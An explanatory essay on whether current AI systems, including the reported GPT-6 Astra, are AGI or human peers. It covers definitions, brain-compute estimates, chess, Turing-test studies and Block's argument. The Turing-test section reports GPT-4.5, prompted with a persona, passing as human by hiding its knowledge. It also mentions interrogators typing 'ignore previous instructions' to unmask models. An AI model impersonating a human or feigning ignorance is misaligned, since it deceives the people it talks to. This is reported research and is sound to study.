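# Whether current computers are peers to humans, and what would close the gap

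## What would make a machine a peer and not a tool?

Computers have outdone people at particular tasks, such as arithmetic, for decades. Researchers mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they discuss whether any computer is a person's equal in a broader sense. The term roughly means a machine with the breadth of human mental ability, at human level or above. In September 2026, two prominent figures in the industry said such a machine now existed.

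OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without that caution that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web pointed out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. Neither executive had said what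 would count as evidence of AGI, and their commercial interests are a reason to ask, though they do not make the claim false.

The AGI Society, an association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, although researchers have proposed many. The Society's list includes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, as well as a coffee-making test, a test for robot students and an employment test. The Society also separated what Astra can do from what OpenAI can do. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model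 had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. A claim that a machine is a peer to humans has to be about one machine, so it can't rest on the combined best results of several systems.

### What kind of system Astra is

Astra is a large language model, and much of the argument about it depends on how such models work. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, they run a huge quantity of text through it, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, fragment of text). The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The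 program shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Grammar alone does not get the penalty very low. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that predicting the next word well also takes considerable knowledge of the world.

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in AI increasingly come from such techniques. It also counts letting a model use more computing power while it answers as one of them.

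A language model answers a question by producing one word at a time, adding each word to the text it uses to produce the next. Its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes and adds them to the new conversation.

That other software is called the harness. It passes the model its inputs, stores its notes or memory, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a web page or running code. A model that works towards a goal in steps this way is called an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the example of a coding agent, in which the harness calls the model, handles its tool requests and determines when to stop.

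An AI model's performance can depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that it is awkward to credit a model with intelligence that depends on its harness, and likens this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the system as a whole, because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be cleanly separable. Any comparison involving Astra therefore needs to specify which harness it used.

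ARC Prize's games are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with each other and with people who have attempted the same tasks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says a high score can establish strong performance on a benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. ARC Prize said much the same about its own result and did not claim that Astra is AGI.

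### Equal in what respect?

A peer is an equal, and two people can be equal in one respect and very unequal in another. The people who argued over Astra in September often had different respects in mind, which is one reason they disagreed about the same results.

In the narrowest sense, a machine is a person's equal if it can do a single task as well. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division. Musser uses the calculator to distinguish the level of an ability from its generality, since calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford emphasized generality when they argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, citing the ability of models at the time to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

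Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, applied a more demanding standard, equality across the whole range of mental abilities. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A system that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but cannot follow a simple story about who hid what from whom would not be a peer by this standard. But people have gaps too. Someone who cannot recognise faces is still the equal of those who can, so anyone who applies the standard to machines has to say how large a gap disqualifies them.

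Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects on different grounds. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do. By this standard, a peer must be people's equal as a learner. Two new warehouse employees, for example, might learn an unfamiliar stock system, one in a morning and the other after ten thousand supervised attempts. They would not be equals as learners, even if they ended up doing the job equally well.

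In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether a model that merely writes things down is the end state, or whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. Brockman called the choice between written notes and changed weights a detail, so long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. His answer leaves open how much experience the system may use to learn, which is Bach's complaint.

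Employers also care whether the work gets done. Engineers at Anthropic give the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. To be a peer at work, a system would have to take on a job on the same terms as a competent employee, including checking the work and fixing what goes wrong. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, described something short of this to Musser. He finds that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but it works faster and so lets him get more done. That makes it a very useful tool, but the person still chooses the problem and answers for the result.

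A machine could also be a peer as a judge of what is true. Philosophers use the phrase "epistemic peer" for someone who is as likely as you to be right on a question, having comparable evidence and reasoning ability. If two equally experienced doctors read the same scan, and one sees a fracture where the other sees none, each has a reason to become less sure. People do not ordinarily give a tool's output this weight; they check it. Brockman told Stratechery that, with about a month to go before a deadline for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, the engineers let a model keep optimising the design without stopping to read its changes. They could do this because they had written the design in a way that allowed them to verify it, so they relied on the verification and did not need the model's opinion. Whether a machine is an epistemic peer starts to matter when it disagrees with a person and no such check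 is available.

People are also equals in moral standing, meaning that each person counts and others owe them consideration. This equality does not depend on performance. A newborn baby cannot add and a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing at all, but both have as much claim to protection as a chess champion. If test scores do not determine a person's standing, a machine would not acquire standing by beating everyone on every benchmark. Brockman said in the same interview that people are valuable "not just because we can do tasks" but because they have feelings and because they matter. On that view, we would need to find out whether a machine feels anything, which a mathematics benchmark does not measure. A machine of modest ability might therefore have standing that a far more capable one lacks.

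Some philosophical traditions, most famously Kant's, base moral standing on the capacity to reason and to act on reasons, so ability would have some relevance to it. But even in those traditions, people share this capacity as equals, and having more of it doesn't give anyone more standing. In ordinary talk, people still mix up questions about ability with questions about moral standing. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superhuman intelligence or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. With moral standing set aside, whether current computers are peers to humans is a question about ability and judgement.

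### How the term AGI came about

The researcher Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He worried that a military production system run entirely by advanced artificial intelligence would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start its build-up first. His definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, covers systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over almost any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

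The term reached AI researchers by another route. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends by email for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and is now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls it as around 2002 and says he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He did not love the name. He observed that no real intelligence is totally general, and that "artificial" fits poorly because the aim was never only to build tools.

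The book described AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and as able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. This put much of the emphasis on learning, whereas Gubrud had mainly described AGI as a replacement for human labour. Both ideas still appear in the definitions that organisations use today.

### Three definitions side by side

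OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Burnell and colleagues treat AGI as matching human cognitive capabilities, which they sort into ten faculties.

| Definition | What one has to measure | Which people the system has to match |
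|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Results across paid work, with little supervision | Unstated |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Experience needed to reach a given level of skill | Members of the general public, in its own tests |
| Burnell and colleagues: human cognitive capabilities | Separate scores for each mental faculty | A representative sample of adults with at least secondary schooling |

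OpenAI's definition usefully concerns real work rather than test questions. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and whatever else a society chooses to reward, so a machine could gain or lose AGI status because the labour market changed, without any change in the machine. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web reported that Brockman relied on this wording in September. It is no easier to test, as Johnson points out that it doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools. OpenAI seems to be losing interest in the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less emphasis on AGI, and Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling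 AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The same machine can be AGI by one of the three definitions and not by another. In an economy of 1,000 equally valuable occupations, a company might train a single system to do 700 of them, unsupervised, better than the people who now hold those jobs, using 100,000 practice runs for each. The system would be AGI by OpenAI's definition because it can do most of the work. But it might need another 100,000 runs to learn one more occupation, which a human newcomer picks up in about 60 attempts. Because it needs roughly 1,700 times as much practice as the newcomer, it would be nowhere near AGI by ARC Prize's definition. It would probably fail DeepMind's as well, because learning is one of the ten faculties and strength in the others does not make up for weakness in it. A machine that learned as quickly as a person but started with a school-leaver's knowledge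 might satisfy ARC Prize's definition on its first day, but it would not outperform experienced workers at most jobs until it had a good deal of training.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a similar test to a claim people do make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition that counts task performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on skill acquisition, and could not be judged under the economic definition for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. That evidence is older than Astra, and a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve little confidence. The disagreement between them is harder to dismiss, because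 the definitions count different things and more data on performance would not change that.

Aguilera Briones also wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it and who gains when a system meets it. For OpenAI, the definition of AGI was once part of a contract. The Stratechery interviewer told Brockman he thought it was finally out of the company's agreement with Microsoft.

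## Why is superhuman computing power not the same as intelligence?

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that some current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Yet they also gave the calculator as an example of something that has superhuman skill but lacks general intelligence, according to the Daily Nous article *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

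The chips that run AI systems do arithmetic too. Nvidia's B200, which is widely used in AI data centres, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI work. A person doing one sum a second without sleeping would need about 63 million years to do what the chip does in one second. But the figure would be the same if the chip spent that second multiplying random numbers. Computing power is how many basic steps a machine can take in a given time and how much data it can store and move while taking them, but which steps it takes depends on the program.

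A good program can make up for a slow machine. Suppose two computers have to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. One makes a million comparisons a second and starts at the top, so it may need a full second. The other makes only a thousand comparisons a second, but it starts in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. It needs at most 20 comparisons and finishes within a fiftieth of a second.

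### One machine for every program

Most machines can carry out only the procedure their makers built into them. Computers are different, for a reason the British mathematician Alan Turing worked out in 1936. He imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which rule to apply next, given the symbol on the current square. Scientific American's *How Alan Turing Invented the Computer Age* gives the examples of one such machine that calculates square roots and another that solves Sudoku puzzles.

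A table of rules is a string of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing designed a machine that reads another machine's table and input from its tape, then carries out that machine's steps one by one. In the passage reproduced in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he states that this single "universal" machine can compute any computable sequence. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, except that its memory is finite. But Turing also proved in the same paper that no machine of this kind can solve certain precisely stated problems.

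Being universal does not give a computer general intelligence, or anything close to it, because a universal computer does nothing useful without a program. A laptop can solve Sudoku puzzles only after someone has written a Sudoku program or found a way to produce one. Turing's result implies that if some program would make a computer think as well as a person, any computer with enough memory and time could run it. The result does not show how to write such a program or whether one exists.

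Speed matters to intelligence in practice, even though speed alone does not produce it. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous report, doubted that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence. Easwaran finds it natural to read Turing as taking intelligence to be behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, and behaviour that comes far too late is not well suited to any of them. A universal machine can imitate any other computing machine given enough time, but it generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If a language model needs a trillion operations to produce each word, a person with a pencil could in principle run the same program, but at one operation a second they would take about 32,000 years per word.

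### How much computing does a brain need?

Researchers have tried to work out how powerful a computer the right program would need, if such a program existed, by estimating how much computation it would take to do what the brain does.

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that did some of the same work. He took the retina to make about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 10⁹ instructions a second for the whole retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

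Both main steps of the calculation are doubtful. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting, as Joseph Carlsmith pointed out in an investigation for the foundation Open Philanthropy. And the amount of computing a piece of brain needs may not be proportional to its size.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer in floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic on numbers in a format like scientific notation. He gave most weight to an estimate based on the signals that nerve cells send one another. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between these cells. If each cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, synapses carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If modeling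 the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought learning would plausibly fit within the same range.

His other approaches gave different ranges, which he summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
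| Moravec: edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith: signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith: neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith: neural networks that classify images, compared with the visual cortex and scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, citing AI Impacts: communication within the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
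| Carlsmith: the most an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | about 7 × 10²¹ |

The last row comes from a physical principle that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Carlsmith did not consider the resulting figure a strict ceiling, because the brain might not use the kind of operations computers perform. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the science was far from settled.

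One B200 chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twenty times Moravec's figure and twice the figure that Carlsmith thought probably sufficient. The largest AI data centres now running have close to a gigawatt of power for their computers. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding server, so a gigawatt would supply around 500,000 chips, which together would perform about 10²¹ operations a second. That is enough for a million brains if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only one if a brain needs as much as 10²¹.

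Memory is scarcer than computing power. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A B200 has about 190 gigabytes of fast memory, roughly one five-hundredth of that. On Moravec's assumption, half a million chips would have the memory of about a thousand brains, not a million. Carlsmith points out that counting operations is not enough to establish which computers could match a person, since a chip that can't store or fetch the data it needs sits idle.

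If computers match the brain in operations per second, slowness is a less likely explanation for what they still can't do. But matching the brain's speed doesn't show that a machine can do everything a brain does, which is why Carlsmith qualified his estimate with "given the right software." The small worm *C. elegans* illustrates how much that condition requires. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 nerve cells since 1986. Even at a million operations a second per cell, the top of the range Carlsmith considered, simulating its nervous system would take about 3 × 10⁸ operations a second, which any laptop can manage. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers had enough computing power and the wiring diagram, but they still didn't know what procedure to run.

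Computing power can, however, help to find the procedure. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that people would not know how to write themselves. Training can take far more computation than running the finished software. ResNet-152, a neural network for recognising images, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AI companies therefore have good reason to want enormous data centres, and sceptics should not dismiss computing power. But the operations only help if training produces the right abilities, and nobody can tell from the size of a data centre which abilities it will produce.

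### What people expected from chess

Chess was the most famous test of whether a computer could do something that seemed to require thought. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories set out how a computer might play it. He first ruled out perfect play by brute force. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side, which gives about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games.

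A machine that examined a billion billion (10¹⁸) of these lines of play every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Different games often pass through the same position, so a machine that never analysed a position twice would have less to do. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. Analysing them at the same rate would still take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

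No plausible increase in speed could close a gap of that size. A chess computer would have to leave out almost every possible line of play, and many people thought that choosing what to leave out required intelligence. Good human players examine only a few lines, chosen by judgement, planning and experience. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program in the 1950s, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. They expected that a machine would need something similar to human judgement, and that a method for selecting promising moves would carry over to other hard problems. Shannon had also hoped that chess would be a "wedge" into problems such as translation and logical deduction. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according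 to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It largely used extended versions of methods that Claude Shannon had already described.

Shannon proposed that a program should look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good each resulting position is. His example formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The program subtracts Black's total from White's. It then works backwards, assuming that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score and that White will pick the move whose worst outcome is least bad. In one case Shannon describes, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays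 the move that leads to +1.

A program can skip much of this work without changing the answer. If it has established that White's first option guarantees +1, and then finds a reply to another move that leaves White at −7, it can drop that move without examining Black's other replies, because they could only lower the move's value for White. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and Newell and Simon were among several people who invented it independently. Looking four moves ahead for each side, with 30 choices every time, means examining about 6.6 × 10¹¹ final positions, which would have taken Deep Blue 55 minutes at about 200 million positions a second. With pruning and the best possible ordering of moves, the number falls to about 1.6 million, which would have taken less than a hundredth of a second.

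IBM's engineers also built special chips to generate and score chess positions. With help from grandmasters, they wrote and tuned a scoring formula far more detailed than Shannon's, and they added a library of openings. None of this was useful outside chess. The chips could only generate moves for chess pieces, and a rule about rooks on open files doesn't apply to a contract or a medical diagnosis. Pruned search works in other games, but someone would have to supply each game's legal moves and a new way to score positions.

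Newell, Shaw and Simon correctly saw that a machine couldn't play chess by examining every possible line of play, but it didn't need the broadly useful judgement they expected. Pruning, fast chips and a good scoring formula for that one game were enough.

Moravec instead took Deep Blue's close match with Kasparov as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. In another 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he calculated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent way of measuring that fraction, and the amount of computing that good chess requires depends heavily on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile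 phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

### One model, many tasks

Learning alone does not make a program general. AlphaGo Zero, a later system from DeepMind, learned to judge positions in the board game Go by playing about 5 million games. Nobody had to write the scoring formula, but the program could still only play Go.

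Unlike Deep Blue, a large language model such as Astra can translate, write code, summarize a contract and explain a chess opening, all with the same weights. Its developers did not write a separate formula for each task, since most of these abilities came from the same training. Someone who wants help with a new kind of document can usually describe what they need in a sentence, whereas Deep Blue's owners would have needed a new engineering project to handle a new task.

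Astra's breadth is a real step towards what a calculator lacks. The usual reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent was that it did only one thing, and that isn't true of Astra. It is harder to settle how far Astra's breadth extends and whether it includes the things people find easy.

### When are sceptics moving the goalposts?

In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies (2006) complained that once a program can do something, people stop treating that ability as a sign of intelligence. AI researchers joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". Shannon wrote in 1950 that a solution to chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

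It can be right to limit a test of intelligence to people after a machine passes it. A high temperature is good evidence of infection, but not in someone who has just left a sauna. Similarly, skill at chess was good evidence of wider ability as long as only people played, because people who play well also reason, plan and learn in other areas. Deep Blue reached the same skill by another route, which showed that a machine could play chess well without that wider ability. Anyone could have checked this by introducing a new piece that moves like a knight or a bishop. A grandmaster would be playing sensibly with it within minutes, but Deep Blue's engineers would have had to modify the machine first.

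Many commentators made a much worse objection to Deep Blue, that it had no intelligence at all because it searched through millions of positions "blindly", without understanding them. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. Each operation of a single neuron is as blind as a step in Deep Blue's search. Grandmasters may work partly by comparing a position with some 10,000 they have studied. They would call this insight because they aren't aware of the comparisons, but a computer that did the same would look plodding.

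McDermott's own objection was that Deep Blue could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won. He called it "a little bit" intelligent, within an incredibly narrow area. His objection differs from the complaint that Deep Blue was only computing, and the difference helps in judging later disputes. A critic can reasonably drop a criterion for intelligence when a machine meets it without having the wider ability expected to come with it, but dropping it because the machine works by mechanical steps is a dodge, since that reason would rule out every possible machine, and the brain too. How a system gets its answers can still matter, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous with the example of a giant look-up table, but the fact that it computes is not enough to show that it lacks intelligence.

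Even fair reasons for dropping criteria can become less convincing when one system meets many of them together. Shannon's list of tasks that work on chess might lead to included translating languages, doing symbolic mathematics and deducing logical consequences. A sceptic could call each of these a narrow trick when separate programs did them, but that reply is much weaker against a single language model that does all three. A sceptic who still thinks something is missing ought to name it, and a way to test for it, before the next system comes out. Toby Walsh expects that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't, which would be a fair challenge if he listed those things first.

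People can also change the standard for intelligence in the machine's favour. Chen and his co-authors use a common definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that language models have no bodies, they reply that requiring a body is biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because their own definition was based on what humans can do. He argued that if controlling a body is one of people's core cognitive abilities, a disembodied alien might be intelligent but lack general intelligence by their definition.

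## Is it enough to behave as an intelligent person does?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judged some current AI systems generally intelligent by what the systems do, setting aside how they work inside. Turing (1950) had proposed judging machines this way in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd.

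In the first form of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. Researchers now usually run a simpler version, the Turing test, in which a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

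The questions can be about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, and spends half a minute on the sum before giving an answer that is off by 100.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail his test, so he claimed only that passing was enough to show thinking. Some critics said that nobody could know a machine was thinking without being the machine. He replied that we can't be another person either, yet we politely assume that other people think. He expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

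### What happened when people played it

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

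They tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and turns them into stock replies. Two of the models played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. The longer set added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and does not pretend to know much.

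| System | Taken for the human by undergraduates | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the human it was competing with. Without the persona, they usually identified it as the machine. Jones and Bergen don't think this dependence on the persona weakens the result much, because developers could train the same manner into a model, and because adapting so easily to an instruction is itself an ability. They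 chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, but then tested it on new participants with preregistered hypotheses, so the 73% isn't just a lucky result picked from many attempts.

Two other groups had run three-party games with older models, and interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. More systems have passed since. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that interrogators now judge three systems with suitable prompts to be the human at least 50% of the time, and they question how well the test measures intelligence.

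The games give good reasons for that doubt. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Ignorance would have exposed a machine in 1950, but GPT-4.5 had to hide some of its knowledge to pass as human.

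ELIZA's score is another reason to be cautious about the test. Workers recruited through Prolific correctly identified the human in about 73% of their games against ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, which is within three points of the 70% Turing forecast. Some of the people it fooled said they thought it was human because an AI would not have been so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems and, more practically, whether it can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. GPT-4.5 could do so for five minutes of typed chat with a stranger who had no special training. Longer games, expert interrogators or a cash prize for being right might have changed the result, though in this experiment people who knew a lot about language models were not consistently better at spotting them.

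### A list of every conversation

A harder game would be better evidence, but some philosophers think that answering well is not the same as being intelligent, however hard the game. Ned Block argued this in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, using an imaginary machine.

People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a team that goes through all of them and records on tape those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up.

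This machine would answer anything sensibly, including questions that no interrogator ever thinks to ask, but it only matches one string of letters against another. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it. Block said the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but we would learn nothing from them about the person copying the moves.

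Block estimated how long the list would be. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller machine would store a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The number of branches would then depend only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, but it would still be 10⁷⁵⁰. On the same assumptions, even one of Jones and Bergen's eight-message games would need about 10⁶⁰ branches, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

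This did not trouble Block, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly. He seems to be right that the definition is wrong if we can even conceive of a machine that replies sensibly without intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language would reveal its lack of intelligence without anyone looking inside it. For example, an interrogator could ask about that morning's news, which happened after the team finished the tape. But Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either.

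The better reply is to stop defining intelligence by behavior but still count behavior as evidence of it. Llama-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights, too few to store 10⁶⁰ ready-made replies, so it must work out most of what it says by a far more compact procedure. On Daily Nous, Maudlin instead concluded that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being bigger than the visible universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

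Block called his machine stupid because someone else had already thought of every answer it gave. He explicitly exempted machines that could learn and solve problems on their own, even if people had built them. A language model that recites a famous poem is repeating someone else's words, but the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September can't have been repeating anyone's solution, because nobody had one.

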